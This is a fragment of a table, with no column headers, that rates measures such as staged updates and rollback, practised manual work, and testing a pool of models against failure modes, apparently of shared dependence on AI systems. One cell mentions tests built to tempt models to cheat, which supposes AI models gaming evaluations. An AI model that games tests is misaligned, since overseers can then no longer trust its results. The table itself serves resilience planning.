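| Staged updates and rollback | Help only if the new version introduced the weakness | Help if the flaw appears quickly | Help if the new behaviour is visible | Help with a faulty update, but not with a withdrawn service |
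| Practised manual work | Helps if people notice the error in time | Helps if people notice the error in time | Helps if people can still overrule the system | Helps, but more slowly and on fewer tasks |
| Testing the pool | Finds shared weaknesses if testers have enough access | Finds flaws that the test cases cover | Finds some shared habits if the tests tempt models to cheat | Little help without an exercise in which access ends |
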